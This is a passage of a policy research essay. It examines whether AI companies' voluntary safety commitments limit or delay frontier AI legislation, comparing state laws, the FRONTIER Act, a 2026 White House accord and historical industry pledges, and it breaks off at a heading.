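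Illinois then adopted the independent audits that the other two states had dropped. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require them of frontier developers every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the audits begin in 2028. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. Otherwise the law closely follows California's and New York's. If there was a limit in September 2025 on the outside checks that states would require, it lasted about nine months.

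The European Union's rules are broader. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The strictest duties start at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A voluntary code of practice sets out the details and also covers large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights. It requires signatories to get outside evaluation unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or they can't find suitable experts. Companies objected that this went beyond the Act.

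The same small group of companies made promises to governments on both sides of the Atlantic. If those promises set the upper limit on what the law requires, European and American rules should require roughly the same things, and they don't. The promises could still limit what American legislatures alone require, but then something about American politics must be part of the explanation.

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), introduced in July 2026, would go further than any of the three state laws. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks within 180 days and review them every year. Large developers would need an annual audit. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a government-licensed independent verification organisation.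 The verifier would judge whether the company's safeguards were good enough, which is harder than judging whether the company had followed its own rules.

The Act would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90. Violations could cost up to $10 million a day. But the Act is only a bill, which LegiScan's tracking page *FRONTIER Act* listed in September 2026 as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

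### Ten duties compared

The table compares the law with the promises duty by duty to show how closely the law follows them. It uses the joint commitments of 2023 and 2024 as its baseline and marks SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act as below, equal to or above them on each duty. The marks reflect only the content of each duty, because counting the fact that statutes are enforceable would put every duty above the baseline.

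| Duty | Promised in 2023 or 2024 | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Yes | Equal | Equal |
| Report on each new model | Yes, including its limitations and risks to society | Below: only catastrophic risks | Below: only catastrophic risks |
| Protect model weights | Yes | Equal | Equal |
| Admit outside checks | Yes, red-teaming by outsiders | Below: the company describes any outside checks it uses | Above: annual audits, plus licensed verifiers for the largest companies |
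| Hold back a model with unacceptable risks | Yes | Below: no such duty | Below: no standing duty |
| Report incidents to the government | Only a general promise to share information | Above: 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Above: 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in immediate danger |
| Report risks from internal use | No regular reports | Above: normally every three months | Above: normally every three months |
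| Protect whistleblowers | No | Above | Equal: no duty |
| Let officials set minimum standards for frameworks | No | Equal: no such power | Above |
| Let officials stop a model | No | Equal: no such power | Above |

California's SB 53 requires more than the voluntary commitments on three duties, less on three and the same on four. The three stricter duties would not be there if the commitments were a strict ceiling on the law, nor the three weaker ones if they were a floor. The FRONTIER Act requires more on five duties, less on two and the same on three. Illinois would be rated the same as California except on outside checks, where its audits go beyond the commitments, and on any power it gives officials to write rules.

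Some of these marks depend on judgment. An auditor who checks whether a company followed its framework may never test a model, so one could argue that Illinois requires something different from red-teaming rather than stricter. A researcher who used companies' documented practice instead of their promises as the baseline would mark weight protection as "above", because 11 of the 16 companies had published no evidence of it. Two people should therefore score the texts separately, as in the study of hearings.

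Two laws can also receive the same mark despite a large difference between them. Under California's SB 53 and the Illinois law, the theft of a model's weights must be reported only if it leads to death or injury. The FRONTIER Act would require a report within 72 hours even if nobody had been harmed. The 2023 promise to share information about dangers was vague, but it was not limited to cases in which somebody had been hurt.

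The promise to hold back dangerous models is the clearest case of a commitment that still goes further than the law. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted its Mythos model to selected organisations because the model was so good at finding security flaws. CSIS considers this consistent with the Seoul commitments but notes that no authority could have compelled it and that another company might have decided differently. Although companies had made this promise, legislators in California and New York did not require the same of everyone. That is hard to explain if promises mainly make legal duties look feasible.

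### Laws that make companies follow their own rules

SB 53 lets each company decide the content of the law's central duty. The law lists ten topics that a company's framework must address, such as how it sets danger thresholds and responds to incidents, but sets no minimum standard for any of them. If a company breaks its own framework, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, that is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue, and for a larger one it is less. Under the FRONTIER Act, each day would count as a separate violation, so a 30-day breach could cost $30 million.

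A law that makes developers' voluntary promises enforceable can discourage ambitious ones. One developer's framework might promise 30 days of outside testing before each release, while another's promises only to consider it. If the first company stops testing after 20 days and the second considers testing but decides against it, only the first has broken its framework, though it tested more. Its lawyers will probably suggest vaguer wording next time. The law may therefore weaken voluntary promises, which neither the ceiling effect nor the trial-run account predicts.

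Anthropic keeps its legal compliance framework and its voluntary policy in separate documents. In December 2025, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework, which it says will serve as its framework under SB 53 and other regulations. Its Responsible Scaling Policy remains a voluntary statement of what it considers best practice, even where that goes beyond or differs from what the law requires.

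Anthropic revised the Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, when SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws in force. The company distinguishes this voluntary policy from the compliance framework it must legally follow, and under that distinction the revision did not change its legal duty. The company could drop a promise that appeared only in the voluntary policy without changing what California could enforce.

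SB 53 would not have prevented Anthropic from also loosening its compliance framework. A company that makes a material change to its framework has to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't need anyone's approval. The new version then becomes the standard it has to meet. If a framework required a company to stop training until certain safeguards were ready, the company could replace that requirement with a promise to weigh the risks, then continue training without the safeguards and still comply.

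Anthropic wrote that the law keeps such commitments from being "abandoned quietly". That is accurate for the compliance framework, though a company may still abandon a commitment if it does so publicly. Publicity might increase pressure for a stricter law, but it doesn't keep the old safeguard in place.

Parts of SB 53 could still apply to the voluntary policy. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever they appear, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. Anthropic could therefore break the law by claiming to follow a voluntary rule that it was ignoring. The law also defines a framework as documented protocols for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The attorney general might argue that the Responsible Scaling Policy fits this definition whatever the company calls it, and a court would have to decide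 whether it does.

The FRONTIER Act would limit how far a company could loosen its own rules. The company would still write its framework, but the framework would have to meet the Under Secretary's minimum requirements. A licensed verifier would also have to assess whether the largest developers' safeguards were adequate. The bill defines safeguards as adequate if they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. New York's new office might set a similar minimum, depending on how far its rulemaking power extends.

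### Whether the limit moves

Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 is largely what a critic would expect. Anthropic (2025) wrote in September that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already followed. It praised the bill for requiring disclosure instead of the technical mandates in SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed a year earlier. A company that supports a law because it already complies gives up little, at least in the short run.

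The endorsement also gave a reason for making existing practice compulsory. Anthropic argued that as models became more powerful, competition would give developers growing incentives to cut back their safety programmes and disclose less. A duty that is no burden to a company today may become a heavy one in two years, when a rival could gain by skipping it. If so, a law that copies current practice prevents a later decline, and comparing the two on the day the law passes will miss most of its value. SB 53 only partly prevents such a decline, since companies can still rewrite their frameworks.

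Anthropic also asked lawmakers to monitor whether the computing threshold missed powerful models, require more detail about tests and safeguards, and let regulators update the rules. The last two requests would have gone beyond SB 53 as California enacted it. In 2026, the company said that transparency rules were no longer enough, and in November Amodei called for mandatory testing and a government power to block models. A company trying to keep the law from requiring more than it had already promised would have little reason to make these proposals, unless it expected them to fail or to come with something it wanted more, such as federal preemption.

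A company's requests also don't set the limits on what legislators do. CSIS recalls that OpenAI openly advocated licences for powerful models in 2023, yet SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 don't require them. Legislators sometimes act first. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 proposal by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal for compulsory government testing before release. That was a year before Amodei's November proposals, and the FRONTIER Act, which included a power to suspend a model, came four months before them. Voluntary commitments didn't stop these legislators from asking for more.

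CSIS finds that state bills that mirrored industry practice passed, while the most demanding proposals gained little support. If voluntary commitments do limit the law, they probably limit what legislatures enact more than what individual members propose. Illinois is the main exception so far. Its required audits don't begin until 2028, so companies have time to seek changes before then.

Federal law could also create a different kind of ceiling. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers on transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting, and its sponsors name SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as its targets. A state could no longer require an audit every six months instead of every year. The Under Secretary could raise the bill's thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but not lower them, so officials could exempt more companies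 over time but not cover more.

### Telling a ceiling from proof that a rule can work

The wording of a law can overlap just as much with companies' earlier promises whether the promises strengthened the law, weakened it or had no effect. Suppose the promises and the law both score 4 on a strictness scale from 0 to 10. If, without the promises, opponents would have convinced the legislature that nothing was feasible and the law would have scored 2, the promises raised its score by 2 points. If the sponsor would have insisted on a 7 and won, the promises lowered it by 3. If the companies' lobbying would have produced a 4 anyway, the promises made no difference.

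Laws also often share wording simply because legislators copy each other. The findings in the New York State Senate's text of RAISE repeat California's almost word for word, and the main change in one of them is from "but" to "and". CSIS suggests a "lock-in effect", in which the final version of SB 53 became a benchmark and the bills in New York and Massachusetts quickly moved toward it. If CSIS is right, any influence the promises had on New York may have come through California, and treating the two laws as separate evidence for a ceiling would count the same decision twice.

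The promises and the laws also share authors and advisers. Rishi Bommasani co-wrote both the study that scored companies on the White House commitments and the California report that preceded SB 53, and he was a vice-chair of a working group on the European code. The same few companies and many of the same campaign groups commented on all these texts. People who believe that frameworks are the right tool may have written them into both the promises and the laws, without the promises influencing the laws.

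A better test is whether duties that go beyond what companies promised are more or less likely to become law when a weaker voluntary version exists. Under the ceiling effect, these duties should fail more often, because companies answer a demand for audits by pointing to the outside testing they already do. They should pass more often if promises make rules look feasible.

The three state laws allow a rough first count. Companies had voluntary versions of outside checks, holding back dangerous models and telling governments about risks. California and New York dropped outside checks, while Illinois kept them. New York also dropped the duty to hold back dangerous models. All three states set deadlines for reporting incidents. The states therefore kept these provisions in four of seven cases (57 per cent). Companies had made no joint promise about whistleblowers, and California and Illinois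 kept provisions on them but New York did not, which is two of three (67 per cent). The difference means nothing with so few cases, since the second figure would have been 100 per cent if New York had kept its whistleblower protection.

The count is also biased because it leaves out anything that Illinois legislators considered but dropped before the final text. A proper study would start from the first draft of every state and federal bill on frontier AI and track what happened to each proposed duty. It would have to compare duties of similar cost, since companies fight expensive duties harder, and an audit costs more than a notice telling employees about their rights.

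Researchers could avoid the problem of cost with an experiment. They would tell a third of the legislative staff taking part that no company gives outsiders access, a third that leading companies let outsiders test some models, and a third that leading companies already undergo full audits. Everyone would then draft a provision on outside audits. The second group will ask for less than the first if there is a ceiling effect, and for more if promises mainly show that rules are feasible. The third group's drafts would show whether staff simply ask for whatever companies already do.

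The reasons people give at the time are also evidence. If a legislator's office deletes an audit clause and writes that the companies' existing tests are enough, that is strong evidence that voluntary commitments are limiting what the law asks. If the office writes instead that there are no qualified auditors, the problem is feasibility, and the office may restore the clause once auditors exist.

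The objection that a measure is untried can be sound. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that the most important requirements in OpenAI's own blueprint for a federal law, including outside audits and evaluations of severe risks, relied on methods that did not yet exist.

Legislators can respond to this by delaying the duty instead of dropping it. Illinois set a start date a year and a half after the governor signed the law. Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would not have to hire a licensed verifier until at least a year after the government had licensed the first one able to do the work. A company that still opposes the duty on terms like these must have a reason other than the lack of auditors. Researchers could record how each developer responds when a bill's sponsor offers to delay the start until auditors are available.

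## Testing whether a voluntary agreement delays legislation

Six AI companies have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026, although no federal law requires it. They also accepted January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The dates are for carrying out the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a voluntary agreement that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed at the White House on 29 September. Senators had been negotiating a federal AI law that month, so the agreement is a good case for testing whether companies' promises delay legislation.

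A voluntary agreement delayed legislation only if it slowed some step toward a law, either after the signing or earlier because people expected the agreement. The lack of a federal law is not enough to show this.

### What the companies signed

President Trump published the one-page text as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*, a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, that "super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the text calls for "four layers of controls and auditing". Companies promise to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, give their oversight staff enough power to stop models from hacking into other systems, admit outside evaluators, and have an independent committee of the board review progress.

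Nobody announced any means of enforcement. Duball reports that Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president spoke in favour of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. House Speaker Mike Johnson gave other reasons for the lack of a law, saying that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the proposals in an earlier House task force report and that consensus was "elusive".

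The companies left more room for legislation. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told reporters that the agreement was "a start", and Basu attributes the same words to Amodei. The text refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations". But David Sacks, by then an adviser to Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to the president's leadership. Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers could reduce the risks.

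Of these remarks, the vice president's comes closest to offering the agreement as a substitute for law, but the administration already held that view. Two weeks earlier, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) had described Trump as still opposed to regulation.

### A bill that had already stalled

In early September, a Senate AI safety bill seemed to be gaining support. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce it within a week. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the draft would have let the federal government block unsafe models, which made it stricter than any state law in that respect, but would also have overridden state AI laws. Senators were also debating a duty of care, under which the commerce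 secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, 2026, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*).

A dispute over how far the bill should go emerged almost immediately, and Gold (2026) was reporting it by 11 September in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*. Five days later, Everett and Gold (2026) described the window for action before the November elections as "essentially shut" in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*. Senator John Kennedy told them that an AI bill would probably be impossible even in the lame-duck session, between the elections and the start of the new Congress.

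On the morning of 29 September, before the companies signed, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks were at a standstill. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, blamed the lack of agreement between the parties and said any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session. Amy Klobuchar, the Democrat working with him, confirmed that the committee would not act before the election.

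The claim that the signing stopped the Senate bill therefore fails a hoop test, because it can be true only if the bill was moving until the signing. A critic could still argue that senators slowed down because they expected a White House agreement. AI companies had been discussing rules with officials there since August. To test this, researchers would need to know when Cruz, Klobuchar and their staff first heard about the agreement, and whether anybody asked them to wait.

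The agreement could also have kept a stalled bill from restarting. Kennedy made his pessimistic prediction 13 days before the pledge, so if the committee doesn't vote in the lame-duck session, that wouldn't by itself show that the pledge caused the delay, though critics may blame it. Forecasts made before a pledge are useful here because nobody could have adjusted them to fit later events.

### What Anthropic's signature added

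Pledges reduce demand for rules most clearly when a whole industry takes part, so the absence of any large developer would have weakened this one. Anthropic's absence would probably have attracted the most attention, because Amodei is the industry's best-known advocate of slowing frontier development. Basu writes that Trump presented the agreement as proof that an industry divided over safety could govern itself. It would have been poor proof of that if only the other five companies had signed.

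How much the signature added depends on what would have happened without it. Anthropic might have refused publicly, or the White House might never have asked. Suppose an undecided senator thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the agreement is adequate. The senator expects Anthropic to sign 95 per cent of adequate agreements and, because it is hard to refuse a president, 70 per cent of inadequate ones. The signature then raises the senator's estimate only to about 58 per cent, whereas a refusal would have lowered it to about 14 per cent. On these numbers, the signature reassures the senator only slightly, but a refusal would have been a powerful argument for a law.

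A critic can therefore argue that Anthropic gave up a chance to discredit a weak agreement. A defender can reply that companies lose influence over the next version if they refuse, and that Amodei limited the damage by calling the agreement a start. Both arguments depend on senators caring what Anthropic does.

The White House might also have gone ahead without Anthropic. Sacks had accused the company of fear-mongering a year earlier, and Basu describes Amodei as a "MAGA bogeyman", so its name would have done little to persuade Trump's supporters. It would have helped more with Democrats such as Klobuchar.

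Several records would help to settle this:

- Dated drafts and invitations would show whether the other five companies had agreed before Anthropic saw the text. If they had, the White House probably didn't need its consent.
- Anthropic's comments on the drafts would show whether it obtained anything in return for signing, such as the outside evaluators or the reference to future laws.
- White House staff could testify about whether they had a plan for a refusal.
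- Memos from Senate offices would show whether anybody cited Anthropic's signature as a reason to wait.

Most of these records will be hard to get. The US freedom of information law doesn't cover the president's immediate staff, and their records normally stay closed for at least five years after the president leaves office. A congressional committee could ask for documents and testimony much sooner. Anthropic could also publish its own correspondence with the White House, which would be an easy way to answer critics if the correspondence supports its account.

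### The ten weeks after the signing

The administration's earlier voluntary review of new models had not satisfied Sen. Mark Warner and four Democratic colleagues, who demanded answers about it in August (Sen. Mark Warner's office, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). The September agreement did not satisfy Warner either. By 1 October, a Republican objection had blocked his AI safety bill, and he promised to keep pushing it (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*, 2026).

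By early December, members of Congress had drafted stricter proposals than before. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three: a revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. MONITOR would require a licence before release. SAFE would place government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for some unintended actions of their models, and allow limits on how fast a developer increases its models' capabilities. Most of SAFE's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

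None of the three would override stronger state laws, although the original FRONTIER Act and the September Senate draft would have overridden some. Hashim and colleagues consider this a remarkable change in what is politically acceptable.

| Kind of pressure | September 2026 | Early December 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictness of federal proposals | Power to block models, with some state laws overridden | Power to block models, with stronger state laws left in place | Up |
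| Support from both parties | Senate talks between the parties, and a FRONTIER Act with a sponsor from each | One bipartisan proposal, SAFE, with a single Republican sponsor | Probably down |
| Calls for a ban | A bill to ban superintelligent AI | The same bill, plus a proposed ban on AI that builds better AI | Held or rose |
| Federal law on frontier AI | None | None | None |

The second row is the best evidence for critics of the agreement. Obernolte, the Republican sponsor of the original FRONTIER Act, is not formally a sponsor of the revised version, though Trahan says they are still talking. The agreement may have given Republicans a reason to hold back, or Obernolte may simply dislike a stricter bill that leaves state laws in place.

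Calls for a ban continued. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced their ban in September, and Casar later called a narrower one a priority for the next Congress, according to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason magazine, November 2026). Sanders repeated the demand in the Senate in early December, according to Newsweek's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*. Outside Congress, Hiscott and Hendrycks reported in October that Team Human, a campaign for an international agreement to slow AI down, had launched.

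State bills provide little evidence about this period because most state legislatures finish their sessions before autumn. California Governor Gavin Newsom had signed a bill before the agreement to create a register of AI auditors by January 2029, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Better evidence will come in early 2027, from the number of bills that states introduce and whether sponsors or opponents cite the White House agreement.

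Overall, pressure seems to have held or risen, but the November elections make it hard to tell why. Democrats will control Congress from January, so they have more reason to write ambitious bills than they had in September. The elections could have raised pressure enough to hide a small drop caused by the agreement.

The companies' promises also became firmer under this pressure. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports that the administration and the companies agreed on the new deadlines on 3 December, the same week as the new bills. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that the agreement had no dates until then and still has no penalties for missing them. The timing fits economic models of forestalling, which predict that companies will promise more when a law becomes more likely, but one coincidence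 in timing is weak support for those models.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, signed on 9 November, was looser than the White House agreement and had different members. The Next Web's November report *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* lists six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. They agreed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. If industry-wide participation is what reduces demand for law, the Paris Call should have had less effect than the White House agreement. It couldn't have prevented the European Union's AI Act, which was already in force, though it might influence how strictly officials enforce the Act. It also didn't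 stop members of Congress from proposing the stricter American bills, which appeared less than a month after it was signed.

### Responsible Care after Bhopal

Older pledges are useful to study because researchers know what happened years later. In December 1984, toxic gas escaped from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical companies started a safety programme called Responsible Care the following year. The main American trade association adopted it in 1988 and required its members to take part, but at first the programme had no outside verification or meaningful penalties.

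Critics often cite Responsible Care as a pledge that prevented legislation. Michael Givel, who studied industry documents for a 2007 article in the journal *Health Policy*, concluded that the programme's main purpose was to improve public opinion while the chemical industry fought stronger legislation. Like Richard Olney's letter about railroad regulation, Givel's finding is better evidence of an industry's aims than of whether it achieved them.

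Congress passed important laws both before and after Responsible Care launched in the United States. A 1986 law made companies report their toxic releases and help communities plan for emergencies. In 1990, Congress ordered new rules on preventing chemical accidents and created an independent board to investigate them. Responsible Care may have weakened the 1990 rules, but it didn't prevent them.

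A dispute after the attacks of 11 September 2001 fits the accusation better. In July 2002, a Senate committee unanimously approved a bill by Jon Corzine that would have made chemical plants assess their vulnerability to attack and consider safer technology. The trade association, which had just added a security code to Responsible Care, lobbied against the bill, and it never reached a vote in the full Senate. Congress did not give the government power to set security standards for these plants until 2006. A bill with good prospects stalled after the industry made a voluntary promise, as we would expect if such promises delay legislation. But the industry's heavy lobbying and the Republicans' winning control of the Senate that November might have stopped the bill even without the promise.

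If Responsible Care did delay any law, the public got little improvement in safety in exchange. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that members reduced their toxic emissions more slowly than comparable companies outside the programme. In 2013, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimated that participation raised plants' toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 per cent.

### The German energy tax

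German industry made a more explicit bargain with the federal government. In March 1995, shortly before the first United Nations climate conference opened in Berlin, industrial associations promised to cut their carbon dioxide emissions or energy use per unit of output by up to 20 per cent by 2005. The government said it would give this initiative priority over new regulation. It shelved a planned ordinance on the use of waste heat and did not pursue an energy tax on industry. A year later, the associations strengthened the pledge and accepted monitoring by an economic research institute.

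Officials were preparing an ordinance and stopped work on it in return for the pledge. The government itself linked the two, which is close to conclusive evidence that the pledge halted the ordinance.

The evidence on the tax is weaker. Helmut Kohl's government wanted any such tax to apply across Europe, and other member states had already blocked the European proposal by the end of 1994. This sequence fits well with Lyon's argument that governments turn to voluntary agreements when a tax is politically infeasible. The pledge may have given Kohl's government something to announce in Berlin in place of a tax it was not going to introduce anyway.

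Germany introduced an energy tax in April 1999, after Social Democrats and Greens had replaced Kohl's coalition, so any delay lasted about four years. Manufacturers initially paid only a fifth of the new rates, but worries about foreign competition could explain that discount even if the pledge had no effect.

No comparable exchange is publicly known in the American agreement. If the White House promised the six companies that it would oppose the Senate bill or delay new rules, a record of that promise would be much stronger evidence than anything the participants said to reporters.

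### A before-and-after test

Researchers can also look for a change in legislative activity. They would count AI bills, new cosponsors, hearings and news articles about AI legislation every week for at least a year on either side of 29 September 2026. Comparing only these two periods would be misleading, because Congress is in session more in some months than in others and nearly everything slows down before an election. Researchers therefore need a comparison topic, such as drug prices, that follows the same calendar but that the agreement could not have affected.

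If A₁ and A₂ are the AI counts before and after the signing, and C₁ and C₂ are the counts for the comparison topic, the estimated effect is

R = (A₂ / A₁) / (C₂ / C₁)

An R below 1 means that activity on AI fell relative to the other topic. Suppose members introduced 54 AI bills in the nine weeks before the signing and 27 in the nine weeks after, while bills on drug prices fell from 90 to 36. R is then 0.5 / 0.4 = 1.25, which means AI bills fell by a smaller proportion than drug-price bills.

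Nine weeks is too short a period to be confident even of that. If bills arrive independently, the 95 per cent range for R runs from about 0.7 to 2.3, so the agreement might have cut activity by nearly a third or more than doubled it. Bills often come in packages, which makes the true range wider. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 30 per cent fall, researchers would need roughly 250 items in each of the four counts. They could easily find that many news articles, but articles are further removed from law than bills or hearings.

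Each measure also needs some care:

- Bills take weeks or months to write, so a bill from October may reflect pressure in July. Researchers should score how strict the bills are as well as count them.
- Cosponsors who withdraw matter as much as those who join.
- Hearings should count from the day a committee announces them, because it may have planned them before the signing.
- News articles about the agreement itself should be left out, or the pledge will appear to increase the pressure for a law.

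Prediction markets could give a quicker answer if any covered federal AI legislation. A fall in the price of "yes" within hours of the signing would mean that traders thought a law had become less likely. However, *The New York Times* reported on the same day that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings. The signing and the report might have pushed the price in opposite directions, so researchers would need minute-by-minute prices to separate the two effects.

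None of these measures would quickly detect a modest delay. If a federal law had a 20 per cent chance of passing each year without the agreement and a 10 per cent chance with it, the agreement would double the expected wait from five years to ten. Yet the chance of no law passing in the first ten weeks would be about 96 per cent without the agreement and 98 per cent with it.

### Pledges made under pressure

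The main weakness of the before-and-after test is that companies and governments choose when to make a pledge, usually when pressure is already high, as it was in September 2026. Two weeks before the signing, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill.

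Alarm after an accident tends to fade by itself. Suppose newspapers publish 100 articles a week about AI legislation after an incident, and the number halves every four weeks. If companies sign a pledge in week four, coverage will drop from 50 articles a week to 25 over the next four weeks, even if the pledge has no effect. Comparing this with coverage of drug prices can't correct for the fading, because no such accident preceded that coverage. Earlier AI incidents that no pledge followed, or accidents in other industries, would be better comparisons.

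The opposite error is also possible. If pressure was still rising when the companies signed, it may be higher afterwards even if the pledge slowed its growth. The stricter bills of December are therefore consistent with the agreement having reduced pressure or having had no effect.

A government that already opposes a law can also cite a pledge as its reason, even if the pledge did not influence it. Trump opposed regulation both before and after the agreement, so his administration's statements should not count as evidence that the agreement delayed legislation. Citing the agreement could still cause delay if it persuades other people. For example, a senator who is unwilling to defend doing nothing about AI may argue for waiting for auditors.

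Researchers should therefore concentrate on legislators who were undecided before the agreement. They could identify these legislators from speeches and cosponsorships before September 2026, then track their actions and stated reasons. If the undecided legislators became less likely to sponsor a bill while committed supporters and opponents didn't change, the agreement would be a more plausible cause than a general loss of interest in AI.

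The 31 December deadline offers another test. If some companies miss it, legislators who were waiting for the auditors should become more willing to support a law. Those who were using the agreement as an excuse should give a different reason for not supporting one.

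## Tracing one company's effect on a bill: California in 2024 and Congress in 2026

An undecided legislator who can't judge how strict an AI law should be may look at what Anthropic asks for. This can help a bill, as in Leicht's idea of industry cover, where a politician who sees that Anthropic can accept the bill concludes that it isn't too radical. It can also hurt a stricter bill, because if the company that seems most favourable to rules asks for a modest law, anyone who asks for more looks extreme. The legislator may reason that a developer so worried about AI would have asked for more if more were necessary.

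How much this matters depends on how far the legislator trusts the company to put its safety concerns ahead of its profits. Suppose a senator thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a strict rule is necessary, and expects Anthropic to ask for it 60 per cent of the time if it is necessary and 10 per cent if it isn't. If Anthropic asks for something milder, the senator's estimate falls to about 31 per cent. A more trusting senator might put the 60 per cent figure at 95, and then the same mild request lowers the estimate to about 5 per cent. A strict request would raise the first senator's estimate to 86 per cent and the second's to 90. On these numbers, a better reputation means that the company's mild requests lower the estimate much further, while its strict ones raise it only slightly further.

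A modest request can still strengthen a law. Suppose that, on a scale of strictness, the rest of the industry asks for 0, Anthropic for 4 and advocates for 10, and that legislators choose the midpoint between the lowest and highest requests they take seriously. If they treat Anthropic's request as the upper limit, the law scores 2. If Anthropic had stayed silent, they might have taken the advocates seriously and passed a law scoring 5, or they might have passed nothing, dismissing the advocates because no developer agreed with them. Two bills on which Anthropic worked closely give some idea of which alternative is more realistic.

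### California's SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. By July, the bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down completely, hire an outside auditor every year and certify under penalty of perjury that they were complying. Developers would also have had to hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. A new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, would have overseen them, and the attorney general could have sued a developer that broke these rules even if nobody had been hurt yet.

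Anthropic objected mainly to that last power. In July 2024, the company wrote to the legislature that it would support the bill if Wiener amended it. The letter spread informally at first, and commenters on *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB-1047 amendments*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, discussed whether it was genuine. Anthropic wanted the state to rely on deterrence. Each developer would write its own safety plan, and if a catastrophe happened, a court would consider the plan's quality when deciding whether the developer was liable. The state could act earlier only in narrow cases, such as when a company had no plan, lied about its plan or posed an imminent danger. Anthropic also asked Wiener to drop the Frontier Model Division. It argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, so detailed rules might force companies to take the wrong ones.

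The threat of a lawsuit is known to be a weak deterrent when the possible damage exceeds what a company can pay. A company worth $20 billion that causes $500 billion of damage can lose at most 4 per cent of what it cost everyone else. It therefore has far too little reason to be careful, and a state that waits for the damage can't make up the difference afterwards.

In August, Wiener gave Anthropic much of what it wanted. He removed the Frontier Model Division and the perjury provision, and limited civil penalties for breaking the main safety duties to cases of actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Developers would have to take "reasonable care" to prevent a catastrophe, instead of providing "reasonable assurance" that they would not cause one. But the bill kept the yearly audits, the shutdown requirement, whistleblower protections and the ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable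 risk of critical harm. It also set up a nine-member board to oversee some of the rules. Wiener said he had not accepted everything Anthropic proposed but believed he had addressed its core concerns.

Anthropic then gave the bill lukewarm support. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) covers its letter of 21 August, in which the company said that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh" its costs but that it was not certain. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

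### Whether the original could have become law

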